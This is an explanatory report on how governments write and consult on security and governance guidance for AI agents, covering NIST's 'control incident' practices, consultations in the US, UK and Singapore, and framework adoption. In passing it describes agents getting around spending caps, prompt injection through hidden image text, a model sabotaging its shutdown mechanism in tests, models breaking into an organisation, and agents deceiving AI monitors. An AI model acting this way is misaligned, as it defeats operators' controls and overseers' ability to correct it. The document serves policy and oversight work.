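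The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody, including an attacker, instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or security measures. If the refund agent found its own way around the $100 cap to satisfy an angry customer, that could be a control incident. If hidden text in a photo tricked the agent into paying $4,000, the agencies would treat the payment as instructed, so it would not primarily be a control incident. An organisation that prepared only for control incidents would therefore need a separate plan for prompt injection.

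The agencies also define near-misses as events that create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without causing one. If the refund agent tried to get around the cap and the payment system stopped it, the shop would lose no money but would learn that the agent may attempt this.

The first practice is written for a far more capable agent than most organizations would use. The agencies advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. They recommend single-use computing infrastructure where possible, strict limits on network access, and close attention to any way an agent could copy a model or run one unobserved. They also want developers to give agents clear written limits as well as enforced ones.

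To prepare their staff, organisations should set criteria for judging an incident's severity, run drills and work with independent outside auditors. Johnson reports that the agencies also want executives to learn of the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. This could slow a restart, but an executive can weigh harm to outsiders against a deadline more freely than an engineer whose job is to meet that deadline.

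The agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, though this is close to common practice. Chris Painter, president of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that leading companies relied almost entirely on AI for this work because of the volume of data. People can't read everything that thousands of agents write, but they can examine a sample, and fixed rules can block network access without anyone reading the output.

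### Telling the government and the people affected

Incident reporting and information sharing have different purposes. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a NIST workshop in May, describes reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, meant to help them learn and prevent further incidents. In the October practices, "Notify Government" is closer to reporting, and "Share Information Publicly" is closer to sharing.

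Neither necessarily helps the organisation whose systems an agent has broken into. That organisation needs to know quickly what the agent accessed and whether it still has a way in. The eighth practice, on coordinating with affected parties, addresses this need. The agencies also advise developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, since a victim may notice an intrusion before the developer does.

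Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the practices for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The objection has merit because the practices are voluntary, so a developer that fears bad publicity can ignore the eighth practice. Victims also can't use a reporting channel without knowing whose agent was responsible. Data breach laws may still require notice, but an agent can disrupt a business without taking any personal data.

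NIST's May workshop drew more than 400 participants, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists areas for future guidance, including evidence collection and how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents.

### Whether the guidance is detailed enough to build from

One criticism of these frameworks is that they describe what to control but not how to build the controls. IMDA recommends an alert when an agent makes too many repeated tool calls, but it doesn't suggest a number. The US agencies recommend mechanisms to block or terminate an agent rapidly but don't define "rapidly", so a shut-off system that takes one second and one that takes ten minutes could both follow the advice.

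The usual argument against including technical detail in a national framework is that it dates quickly. The US agencies expect new solutions to keep changing how organisations carry out their practices. GovTech's experience supports this argument. Its first design for connecting coding assistants to approved tools required complex software containers on developers' own machines. By the second phase, GovTech had replaced these with sandboxes built into the assistants. A national framework that prescribed the original design would already have needed correcting.

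Frameworks can also refer readers to other documents for detail. The US agencies link their recommendations to specific items in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and IMDA uses case studies and GovTech's catalogue. Separate documents are easier to update, but a small company may not have anyone who can turn their guidance into working software.

The reply is convincing for software designs but less convincing for testing, because the number of runs needed to find a rare fault doesn't depend on which model the agent uses. IMDA could give worked examples of how to calculate that number without guessing which products will exist next year. It could also suggest starting values for alerts and shut-off times, which each organisation could adjust to its own risks.

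## How public consultations on agent guidance are run

Agencies that write guidance on AI agents can't see how most organisations use AI agents. Unless someone tells them, they don't know how often a shop manager rejects a refund or what alert threshold a bank has chosen. They therefore invite outside comments, and what a comment can change depends largely on how complete the draft is.

| Procedure | When the issuer asks | What a reply can change | What it can't change |
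|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Before drafting | Which problems the guidance covers, and the evidence its writers have | Wording, because there isn't any yet |
| Call for views | While exploring a subject | What the issuer studies or discusses next | A recommendation, unless the issuer later writes one |
| Comments on a draft | Before the final version | Wording, missing controls, and sometimes whether the document appears at all | Parts that the issuer hasn't shown anyone |
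| Feedback on a "living document" | After publication | The next version | What organisations have already done under the current one |

Suppose an agency wants to advise shops on how managers should approve refunds proposed by AI agents. If it consults a shop owner before drafting, the owner can explain that fraudsters split large claims into small ones, and the agency may decide to cover daily caps on refunds. If it consults on a draft, the owner can object to a particular sentence. Six months after publication, the owner can report that the managers have stopped reading the approval requests, which nobody could have known at the start.

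### Before drafting: the US request for information

On 8 January 2026, NIST opened its request for information (RFI) on agent security under docket NIST-2025-0035. It accepted comments for 60 days, until 9 March, and only through the federal government's online portal. NIST particularly wanted to hear from developers, deployers and computer security researchers.

The RFI contains 24 questions on five topics. For example, NIST asked which threats are unique to agents and whether anyone has working methods for undoing an agent's unwanted actions. It also asked how widely organisations have adopted existing cybersecurity guidelines and what obstacles they face. The shop's owner could have answered the last question, but most of the others need a specialist, and a customer could have answered very few.

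NIST told respondents who were short of time to focus on nine questions, all from the first four topics, which cover threats, controls, assessment and monitoring. Respondents who answered only those nine would skip the fifth topic, which covers where government collaboration would help most, what needs more research and how other countries handle the problem. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, arranged its reply by NIST's topic numbers and gave priority to the questions NIST had marked. NIST accepted relevant material on other points but didn't want comments on people using agents to carry out cyberattacks.

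NIST promised to post every relevant comment that arrived on time, without redaction, and warned respondents to leave out anything confidential. This policy lets outsiders read the responses, but it also gives a company that has lost data to a hijacked agent a good reason not to report the incident, even though its account might be the most useful evidence NIST could receive.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026), which NIST released in May, describes where commenters agreed and what they wanted the government to do. One of its five authors had also been the contact person for the RFI. The comments are public, so readers don't have to rely on the agency's summary. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), a think tank, reviewed the filings separately and published an account of the most common positions.

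It is harder to tell what NIST did with the comments. An RFI has no draft to compare with the final text, and NIST said only that responses "may inform" its guidelines, evaluations and other work on agents.

### While exploring a subject: the UK call for views

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together four UK regulators, covering competition, financial services, data protection and communications. Its *Call for Views* (2025) ran from 10 October to 6 November 2025, which gave respondents four weeks, less than half the time NIST allowed.

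Its six questions were much broader than NIST's. The DRCF asked:

- which regulatory challenges organisations face when they develop or adopt agents
- where the law most needs to be clearer
- how current regulation helps or hinders innovation
- what informal advice or support would be useful
- whether particular sectors have their own concerns
- what risks and opportunities lie ahead

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) invited developers, deployers, lawyers, academics and civil society groups to answer its questions by email, and told them it did not plan to give advice in return. A small business could answer most of the questions without employing an engineer.

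Respondents to the DRCF had reason to be careful about what they disclosed. The DRCF isn't a legal entity, so it treated each reply as information submitted to all four regulators. A company that described its trouble complying with data-protection law would be telling the regulator that enforces that law. Someone could also obtain the reply through a freedom of information request.

*UK DRCF highlights risk-based approach to agentic AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the DRCF would release details of the results in January 2026. The DRCF then used themes from the replies to its call in two roundtables, which its *Thematic Innovation Hub* page announced for February in London and Edinburgh. Its research paper, *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), followed on 31 March. The paper draws "some insight" from the call, and the DRCF warns readers not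 to treat it as present or future policy. The DRCF combined the replies with desk research, hypothetical future scenarios and workshops for its regulators' experts, so readers can't easily tell which ideas came from outside.

On 10 April, the DRCF (2026) published eight takeaways from its consultation. They combine the written replies with comments from the roundtables and other events. The DRCF didn't publish the replies with the takeaways or say how many it received. Although it had invited academics and civil society groups, the takeaways mostly describe what "firms" and "industry" wanted, and all three participants it quotes work for companies.

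The DRCF opened a broader consultation in June. Its *Call for Input* (2026) covered both generative AI and agents, and invited consumers to explain which risks they would tolerate in exchange for the benefits.

### Comments on a draft: Singapore's security addendum

On 22 October 2025, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2025) published a draft addendum on agents to its existing guidelines for securing AI systems. It took comments by email for ten weeks, until 31 December. The agency welcomed contributions from "the AI and cybersecurity community", a narrower invitation than the DRCF's, and set no questions in its announcement.

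When a consultation has no set questions, respondents can comment on whatever they think matters, down to a single word, but their replies are harder to compare. If one company objects to a control and forty others don't mention it, the agency can't tell whether the forty agree with the control or never read that page.

The agency had worked on the draft with partners from industry, government and other countries before the public saw it. This probably saved the agency from obvious mistakes, but it also meant that everyone else was commenting on decisions the partners had helped to make.

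The final addendum came out on 17 June 2026. On its page for the document, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore gives the consultation dates and thanks its partners in general terms, but it doesn't summarise the comments or explain what it did with them. Some respondents published their own comments, including the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG), in *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025), and the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, in *Request for Comment Response* (2025). These two responses are dated 30 and 31 December, the last two days of the consultation.

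An outsider can compare the draft with the final version and look for changes that these two organisations asked for. But a matching change may not be due to their requests, because unpublished replies may have asked for it too, or the agency may have thought of it independently.

Other guidance can borrow from a draft before it is final. IMDA took its description of agentic systems from the Cyber Security Agency's draft addendum, and launched its own framework three weeks after comments on the addendum closed. If a commenter had persuaded the agency to correct that description, they would have had to persuade IMDA separately to change its framework.

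### A full cycle: AI Management Essentials

The UK's AI Management Essentials was a self-assessment questionnaire for organisations that develop or use any kind of AI, not only agents. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wanted to help businesses, especially small ones, check whether they were managing AI sensibly. It consulted on a draft for twelve weeks, from 6 November 2024 to 29 January 2025.

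The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials* (2025) is a much fuller account than any of the agent consultations above has produced so far. The department asked 16 questions and received 65 responses, 61 through an online survey and four by email. Officials read every answer to the open questions and sorted them by theme. The document covers eleven of the questions in order and gives the government's reply after each group.

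The replies give reasons, including for refusals, so respondents who disagree still know that someone considered their point. For example, some respondents wanted the tool linked to specific laws and standards, but the department declined because there are so many of them and they change so quickly.

The vast majority of respondents thought the tool was valuable, but the department decided not to publish it. Respondents pointed out that organisations of different sizes and roles need different advice. A company that buys its AI, for instance, often can't find out what data the supplier used for training, so it can't answer questions about that data. Many respondents suggested separate routes through the questionnaire. The department concluded that the tool was too broad and said it would work on simpler guidance for small and medium-sized businesses that deploy AI. It also pointed to support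 that businesses could already get elsewhere, so the comments may not have been the only reason for the decision.

Comments on a draft can therefore stop a document as well as improve it, as happened here even though some respondents wanted a better version of the tool.

Two of the questions were about requiring government suppliers to complete the questionnaire. Most respondents thought this would encourage good practice, but most also thought it could hurt competition by burdening small firms. The department dropped the idea along with the tool.

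The consultation had weaknesses too. Respondents asked for concrete recommendations to go with the questionnaire, and the department replied that it had always planned to include some but had left them out of the consultation. People therefore spent time requesting something already planned, and they could not comment on its quality. The department's response also uses phrases such as "vast majority" and "a number of" without percentages, so it is unclear how divided opinion was on the closer questions. The response took more than ten months to appear. If a response on agent guidance took as long, the products it discussed would have changed by the time respondents read it.

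### Consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three government consultations on AI, none of them specifically about agents. They looked at who replied, how the government had informed and reached people, and whether it showed that it had used the replies.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models that anyone can download | National plan for adopting AI ethically | Responsible AI |
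| Open | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest groups | Individuals 74%, firms 9% | Academia 58%, private sector 25% | Individuals 36%, firms 24% |
| Reporting back | Final report mentioned the consultation | Final plan said that comments had improved it | Interim response linked concerns to planned measures |

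Colombia's process was the most rushed. The ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened, didn't attach it to the announcement, and published the final plan six days after comments closed. The final plan kept the draft's structure and didn't identify any changes. When the researchers asked, the ministry replied that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and included relevant ones. Without a list of changes, nobody outside the ministry can check whether it did.

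The US agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. NIST's 2026 list of nine priority questions was a sensible way to reduce that problem, even if it steered people away from the fifth topic.

Australia made the most effort to reach people. It took written submissions and held roundtables and an online town hall, with 549 attendances in total. Respondents could mark a submission as confidential, and Australia published the other 447. This is a reasonable compromise between NIST's rule of posting every response and the DRCF's practice of posting none, because a company can describe an embarrassing failure in confidence while other responses are still published.

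Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really listened. They point out that less than 1% of each country's population replied, but this is a poor test because 1% of the United States would be more than three million comments, too many for any agency to read carefully. Who replies matters more than how many do, and Aaronson and Moreno describe the American respondents as insiders. Yet three-quarters of the comments came from individuals, a third of them anonymous. Some of these people may have been engineers who work on the technology, but there is no way to tell from an unsigned comment.

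The study's verdict on Australia also seems harsh. It reports that the Australian government responded to specific submissions and set up a temporary expert group on AI safeguards, partly because respondents had asked for specialised oversight. The criticism fits the other two governments better. The study also covers only countries that published the comments they received, and governments that keep comments private may well do worse.

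### After publication: Annex B of the Singapore framework

Unlike these consultations, IMDA's has no closing date. Annex B of the Singapore framework invites feedback and case studies through an online form. At the launch, MDDI welcomed feedback from all "interested parties", so in principle customers can respond as well as banks.

IMDA suggests two groups of questions. The first group covers whether the introduction describes agentic systems accurately, whether the descriptions are complete enough to give readers a clear overview of the governance challenges, and whether any risks are missing. The second covers whether the four dimensions of the advice are practical and applicable, whether there should be others, and which further challenges or good practices belong under each.

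The questions mostly invite additions, though a respondent can answer that a dimension isn't practical. IMDA doesn't ask what it should cut or how much the advice costs to follow. Someone may need to ask these questions about a document that grows this quickly, particularly if it is meant for small businesses.

In its call for case studies, IMDA asks organisations to describe how they have applied one of the four dimensions to a real agent. Version 1.0 listed eleven kinds of example that IMDA particularly wanted, such as how a company gives agents their own identities, decides when a person must approve an action, or sets alert thresholds. The framework gives few specifics on these points, so IMDA seems to have been looking for companies that had already worked out the details. Version 1.5 dropped the list and asked organisations to keep sending examples.

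IMDA warns that it may use anything it receives in a later version, and promises to acknowledge contributors. In version 1.5, it thanks eight government agencies and 62 organisations listed under "Industry". The 62 include organisations that aren't companies, such as the Singapore Computer Society, a professional association. None of the 62 is recognisably a trade union or a consumer association, although one of the government agencies is responsible for consumer protection.

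IMDA published no submissions with either version. Version 1.5 opens with a list of its main changes, which is more than the Cyber Security Agency provided for its addendum, but the list doesn't link changes to comments. The acknowledgements name contributors such as Mastercard, but they don't identify which organisations criticised the text and which supplied an example, or show whether IMDA accepted what they contributed.

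The lack of a deadline lets IMDA act quickly. Its text of 20 May doesn't list a case study from the drug company MSD among its additions, but its text of 5 June, 16 days later, does.

### Whether this is consultation or co-drafting

In a consultation, outsiders comment and the issuer decides what to write, while in co-drafting they supply some of the text. Annex B invites both kinds of input. IMDA writes the advice and can ignore any comment on it, but companies supplied most of the case studies. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* states that the law firm's head of technology contributed some of the additions. IMDA doesn't name the firm in its acknowledgements, perhaps because he contributed through another organisation.

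Aaronson and Moreno use a scale of public participation that runs from informing people, through consulting, involving and collaborating with them, to letting them decide. They found that all three governments informed and consulted people but did little to involve them. The companies in IMDA's case studies have come closer to collaboration. A customer who fills in the feedback form is only consulted, and can't submit a case study unless they run an agent.

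There are good reasons to let companies write part of the guidance. They know how tired employees respond to approval screens, and they can supply worked examples, which other companies can copy more easily than principles. An agency that wrote all the examples itself would have to invent many of them.

The arrangement also gives contributors free publicity in a government document. Several sell the products they describe, including Terminal 3, which sells a payroll agent, and X0PA, which sells recruitment software. IMDA asks for examples of "responsible deployment", so a shop whose agent paid out $4,000 because of a doctored photo has little reason to submit its case, even though other shops would probably learn more from it than from another success.

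## What respondents say and what changes as a result

Cybersecurity Dive reported from the public docket, as comments closed in March 2026, that more than 930 organisations and individuals had answered NIST's request for information (RFI) on agent security. It is fairly easy to find out what the larger organisations wanted, but much harder to show that any of their comments changed official guidance in the United States or elsewhere.

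### What respondents told NIST

NIST's official account, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that worry about these threats is a barrier to adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. For example, a shop can already keep a clerk's account out of the payroll records, but an agent may also follow instructions written in a customer's photo.

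Respondents wanted the government to give guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards. The banking and software trade groups, for instance, asked NIST to publish reference implementations, which are working examples that other organisations can copy.

The finding about adoption needs some caution because it comes from people who chose to answer a request about security, many of whom sell security products. One trade association told NIST that the main obstacle to adoption was old computer systems that agents can't safely connect to.

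The Technology Policy Institute's review is more detailed but covers far fewer comments. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted just over 80 "substantive" comments, fewer than one in ten of the total, and didn't explain how they chose them. They agree with the official review that the most common request was for NIST to add material on agents to its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one.

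Respondents considered prompt injection the most serious threat. Several companies wanted at least one fixed control outside the model. Two research groups cited attacks that got past models' defences more than 90% of the time. Respondents generally wanted human oversight to increase with the stakes. Docusign, which sells software for signing contracts, described an agent renewing a $1 million contract with no checkpoint.

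Researchers at Princeton argued that agents in critical infrastructure need to be between 99.9% and 99.999% reliable. The upper figure would be very hard to verify, because a tester would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident of it. This is the same calculation used in the shop example, where a one-in-1,000 fault called for about 3,000 test runs.

### Whether agents need new rules

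The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology firms, opposes laws written specifically for agents. In its *Response to Call for Views*, sent to the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, in November 2025, it argued that most of the legal questions aren't new. Driverless cars have already raised the question of who is liable for a machine's mistake, and consumer protection law applies to a shop whether a clerk or an agent refuses a refund. CCIA also wants to avoid artificial distinctions between technologies that change quickly. This worry is reasonable, since official definitions already differ on whether a read-only research tool counts as an agent.

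In its US submission, CCIA (2026) asked the government to define the safety outcomes it wants and let companies decide how to reach them. It would accept new laws only where someone can demonstrate a gap in existing ones. CCIA wants a person to confirm high-impact actions, such as financial transfers, but argues that requiring approval for every action would remove the efficiency that makes agents useful. It also warns that mandatory public disclosures could show attackers where a model is weak.

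In *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Mallah (2026) calls for much stronger safeguards and argues that organisations should treat advanced agents as untrusted until someone has verified them. Agents improve while guidance is being written and adopted, so rules designed for today's agents will be out of date when they take effect. As evidence that the risk is already present, Mallah cites tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

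Several of Mallah's proposals go beyond anything CCIA suggests:

- People with no commercial interest in an agent should identify its risks.
- An agent should need a person's fresh approval to start more agents than its limit allows.
- In higher-risk deployments, monitoring systems should be able to shut an agent down, not merely alert someone.
- Suppliers should disclose every component of an agentic system, including its model, tools and known vulnerabilities.
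- Organisations above a certain size or level of capability should have to report incidents.

The two submissions differ in tone but agree on several points. Both want humans to approve irreversible actions and the government to favour secure products when it buys software. Both also rely on existing law. CCIA argues that consumer protection law already provides a baseline for accountability, while Mallah wants NIST to work with legal authorities to clarify that developers and deployers are already liable for harm. Both use aviation as a model, CCIA for its move towards performance-based rules and Mallah for its compulsory incident reports and independent investigations.

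The respondents differ most over independent assessment and compulsory reporting. Mallah has the better argument on reporting. CCIA wants evidence of a gap before anyone passes a law, but companies hold much of that evidence and have good reasons to keep it private.

The case for independent assessment is less clear because a small business may not be able to afford it. Mallah partly addresses this by matching the depth of assessment to the agent's autonomy, authority and likely impact, so a read-only assistant would need much less scrutiny than a group of agents making payments.

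In July, four months after the RFI's deadline, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, one of the respondents. The incident made Mallah's warnings look less speculative, but it didn't show which of the proposed rules would have prevented it.

### Which security problem to tackle first

Security specialists disagreed about priorities. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* summarises two submissions. The Cybersecurity Coalition considers agents an evolution of AI and wants NIST to build on existing standards but revise its guidance often. The Better Identity Coalition wants NIST to start with identity.

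The software that online shops use to block bots may also block an agent that a customer has authorised to buy a kettle. The Better Identity Coalition wants standard ways to prove that a particular person authorised a particular agent to do a particular task, without that person having to hand over a password.

The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in, told NIST that the most pressing threat is people's widespread habit of giving agents their passwords, not any new technical attack. If a clerk gives the refund agent her login, the agent can open everything she can, and the shop's records will show her making refunds that she never saw.

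This conflicts with the ranking Wallsten and Oh Lam found, which put prompt injection first. The two problems also make each other worse, because a planted instruction can do more damage if the agent is using a clerk's full account. An agency with time to write only one guide could sensibly start with credentials, because engineers already know how to give software its own limited account, but nobody has a reliable way to stop models from following planted instructions.

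Respondents also disagreed over how far to trust AI-based defences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended combining fixed controls with defences that can reason in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). CCIA made the same case by comparing agents to cars, which need brakes as well as a driver who can spot a hazard. Mallah would use AI-based defences only as a supplement, because an agent that can deceive a person might also deceive a model that supervises it.

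All three could accept a refund agent with a fixed daily cap and a second model that checks photos. They would probably disagree about whether good performance by the second model justifies raising the cap.

The Cybersecurity Coalition and Mallah also differ on who should do the checking. The coalition recommends internal assessments as a baseline, while Mallah considers self-assessment insufficient. Yet the coalition also reports that attack tests on companies' AI systems often expose failures within minutes, which suggests that these companies may not be the best judges of their own work.

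### What NIST has published since

Some of NIST's later work resembles what respondents wanted. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing federal rules and guidance on incidents don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA defined a "control incident" to cover roughly such cases. They also linked their advice to specific items in NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework, in line with respondents' most common request.

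But the agencies didn't attribute any of these changes to the comments. By then several AI companies had reported that their models had broken into real organisations, which alone would have justified a new definition.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a NIST series on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authorisation. The identity groups asked for work on this subject, but that doesn't show that NIST addressed it because of them.

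The evidence for influence is even weaker in two other cases. NIST's November draft on attacks draws on a literature review, conversations with experts and the agency's own research, and doesn't list the RFI comments among its sources. NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, before the comment period closed, so the full set of comments can't have prompted it.

### What the UK regulators drew from their responses

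In its March 2026 paper on agents, the DRCF drew on views from industry, academia and civil society without attributing particular points to any of them.

In one of its conclusions, all four regulators agree with CCIA that agents are subject to existing UK rules. The regulators enforce those rules, so they would probably have reached this conclusion without CCIA.

The DRCF was less receptive on competition. CCIA had warned that early or overly broad intervention would discourage investment, but the DRCF still warns in its paper that agents could lead to highly concentrated markets and leave users unable to switch suppliers. It also points out that the competition regulator can impose requirements on the largest technology firms.

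The DRCF's eight takeaways, published ten days later, are easier to connect to respondents because the DRCF attributes many of them to firms. Firms wanted duties to depend on what a system does and how much autonomy it has, not on whether someone calls it an agent. Another idea was that an agent's authority should expire when it finishes its task, such as securing a mortgage. The takeaways also include a call for tiers of liability when one company's agent works inside another's systems.

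The March paper makes a related recommendation that deployers define clear thresholds for when an agent must seek human approval. It also notes that customers may find it hard to contest an agent's refusal of a refund, a problem companies have less reason to mention. A civil society group may have raised the second point, or the regulators may have thought of it themselves.

### What changed in the Singapore framework

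Version 1.5 drew on feedback from more than 60 companies about systems with several agents, agents from outside suppliers, and automation bias, according to *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a note by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. The table compares IMDA's list of main changes with the publicly known requests.

| Addition in version 1.5 | Known request | Link |
|---|---|---|
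| Section on systemic and multi-agent risks | Industry feedback on systems with several agents | Topic known, requester unknown |
| Outside suppliers as a risk factor | Industry feedback on agents from outside suppliers | Topic known, requester unknown |
| System complexity as a risk factor | None published | Not shown |
| Tracking reviewers' override rates and response times | Industry feedback on automation bias | Topic known, requester unknown |
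| Controls, logging and monitoring among an agent's core components | None published | Not shown |
| Newer protocols, especially for purchases by agents | None published | Not shown |
| Separate roles for platform providers and system providers | None published | Not shown |
| Advice on choosing between system rules and prompts | None published, though companies asked NIST for controls outside the model | Not shown |
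| Reviews of changes to an agent | None published | Not shown |
| More on lost skills and business continuity | None published | Not shown |
| Case study on OpenClaw | None published; IMDA wrote it | Not shown |
| Case studies from 14 outside organisations and GovTech | IMDA's own call for case studies in version 1.0 | Clear, because IMDA names the contributors |

Even the three partial matches are weak evidence. A company that commented on automation bias may have asked for more advice, less advice or something different from what IMDA added. Version 1.0 already covered automation bias and errors that spread between agents, so IMDA may have planned to expand these parts anyway.

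Readers can infer little about a change from a contributor's name. In the new material on protocols, IMDA cites three for purchases by agents, from OpenAI, Google and Alipay. Google and Ant International, which runs the Alipay+ payment service, both contributed to version 1.5, and either could have suggested its own protocol. But IMDA could also have found all three with a quick search, and it cites OpenAI's even though it doesn't thank OpenAI as a contributor.

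IMDA also made changes that it did not list. It now defines agentic systems as software systems made up of one or more agents, rather than by their ability to plan across several steps. It added decision-making to the usual features of an agent. It also dropped a remark that several agents can sometimes improve performance, and added that no single arrangement of agents suits every task. IMDA had asked readers whether its descriptions were accurate, so these edits could well be responses to comments.

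Only 14 of the 62 organisations that IMDA thanks under "Industry" appear in the new case studies. Box Commons, one of the other 48, argued in its *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* that security and safe behaviour are separate problems. Its example is a system that was technically secure but treated a user's distress as ordinary conversation instead of a crisis. IMDA's list of main changes includes nothing on users in distress. Box Commons may have raised the issue with IMDA without success, or it may have commented on something else.

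### Who responds

Wallsten and Oh Lam list 71 respondents to NIST, counting CrowdStrike's two filings as one respondent. The categories below are based on each respondent's name and main activity, so a few are debatable.

| Type of respondent | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 40 | Google, Okta, JPMorgan Chase |
| Trade associations and industry groups | 13 | CCIA, Frontier Model Forum |
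| Universities and their research centres | 5 | Princeton, MIT |
| Think tanks and other non-profits | 5 | Competitive Enterprise Institute, Partnership on AI |
| Standards bodies | 2 | OpenID Foundation |
| Government agencies | 1 | California Privacy Protection Agency |
| Hard to classify | 5 | Aegis Protocol |

Companies and industry groups make up 53 of the 71 listed respondents, or about three-quarters. Most of the companies sell software, security or advice. Only a few, such as JPMorgan Chase, are mainly customers for this technology. The list has no recognisable consumer association or trade union, and the California agency probably comes closest to representing consumers.

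The list is incomplete, which may exaggerate industry's share. It leaves out the Future of Life Institute, Box Commons and the Integrity Institute, although the latter's *Response to CAISI Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* shows that its members replied. But it also omits two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition. More than 800 other comments came from organisations and individuals that nobody appears to have sorted by type. Some could be from customers or from employees who supervise agents.

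The pattern in Singapore is similar. Roughly 55 of IMDA's 62 industry contributors appear to be companies. The exceptions include Interpol, two professional or trade associations and the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and PwC are on both the Singaporean and American lists. Salesforce also took part in the DRCF's work, so it has advised officials in all three countries. Similar advice in three official documents may therefore partly reflect the same company's input.

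The invitations help explain who replied. NIST announced that it was seeking insights from industry, academia and the security community, which leaves out the shop's customers and most of its clerks. Yet a clerk who reviews refund requests all day knows when people stop reading them, and a customer knows whether anyone answers the contact number after the agent refuses a claim.

### Whether vendors should shape guidance on their own products

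Several companies recommended approaches to NIST that are close to what they sell. Okta, which manages logins, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy, which registers internet domain names, proposed a naming service for agents based on domain names. HAI.AI proposed its own system for signing messages between agents. If NIST built its guidance around one of these designs, competitors would have to adapt their products, and the company behind the design would gain an advantage that could last for years.

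Wallsten and Oh Lam take this risk seriously but doubt that any one company could currently control the outcome. The respondents work on many parts of agentic systems, including models, logins, cloud services and monitoring, and their interests often conflict. Wallsten and Oh Lam are more worried that the standards process could turn one design into a barrier for newcomers. They found only one respondent, the App Association, that directly warned that guidance could shut out small developers.

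Consulting many vendors protects less well against interests they all share. Nearly all of them benefit if more organisations use agents, and few would profit from telling the shop that an ordinary program with fixed rules could handle its refunds. IMDA does give that advice, which suggests that an agency can consult mostly companies and still include advice that doesn't help their sales.

The case for listening to vendors is that they see how people really use agents. The OpenID Foundation learned about password sharing partly from systems its members had observed in finance, health care and government contracting. An agency couldn't have learned this from technical papers, and the companies where it happens are unlikely to publicize it.

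Vendors' evidence is generally more useful for identifying problems than for choosing solutions. Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which doesn't sell login software, also calls agents' broad, long-lasting credentials a basic design failure and wants a reliable way to verify who controls an agent. The case for giving agents their own identities therefore doesn't depend on trusting Okta. GoDaddy's argument for basing those identities on domain names has no independent support in these submissions, so NIST should examine it more sceptically.

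Agencies could ask respondents to declare which of their products would benefit from a recommendation. They could also interview clerks and customers, because few of them will answer 24 technical questions on a federal website.

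## What counts as adopting a voluntary framework

IMDA thanks 62 organisations under "Industry" in version 1.5 of the Singapore framework. They have presumably all heard of the framework, but it is harder to tell whether they have adopted it. People use "adopt" for anything from praising a document to redesigning a payment system, so a count of adopters means little without a definition of the term.

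### Five stages of uptake

Uptake has five stages, and the later ones need much stronger evidence.

| Stage | Evidence needed | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Someone responsible for agents knows that the document exists and roughly what it covers | The owner has read a summary |
| Public endorsement | A public statement of support | The shop's website praises the framework |
| Mapping | A comparison of existing practice with the text, including any gaps | The owner notes that the $100 cap matches IMDA's advice, but that nobody tracks how often managers reject refunds |
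| Changed practice | Dated records from before and after, and a reason that links the change to the framework | The shop starts tracking rejections, and the minutes of the meeting cite IMDA |
| Reduced harm | Fewer or smaller losses than the organisation would have had without the change | Wrong refunds fall, and the owner can rule out other causes |

Organisations can skip stages. The shop could change its practice without ever endorsing the framework in public.

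Timing alone can't show that a framework caused a change. If a shop capped its refunds in February, a month after IMDA launched its framework, the owner may have been reacting to a fraudulent claim. Meeting minutes or a work order from the time would be better evidence of the reason than an interview a year later.

Some changes also leave nothing to inspect. For example, the owner might read IMDA's advice that fixed rules suit some tasks better and stop using the agent. The framework would have had an effect, but the shop would never appear in a case study about agents.

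Few small deployers could reach the last stage by themselves. Suppose the refund agent makes one wrong payment a month on average, and a new control halves that. For an 80% chance of distinguishing the improvement from luck, at the usual 5% significance level, the shop would need this many months of records both before and after the change:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 0.5) / (1 − 0.5)² ≈ 47

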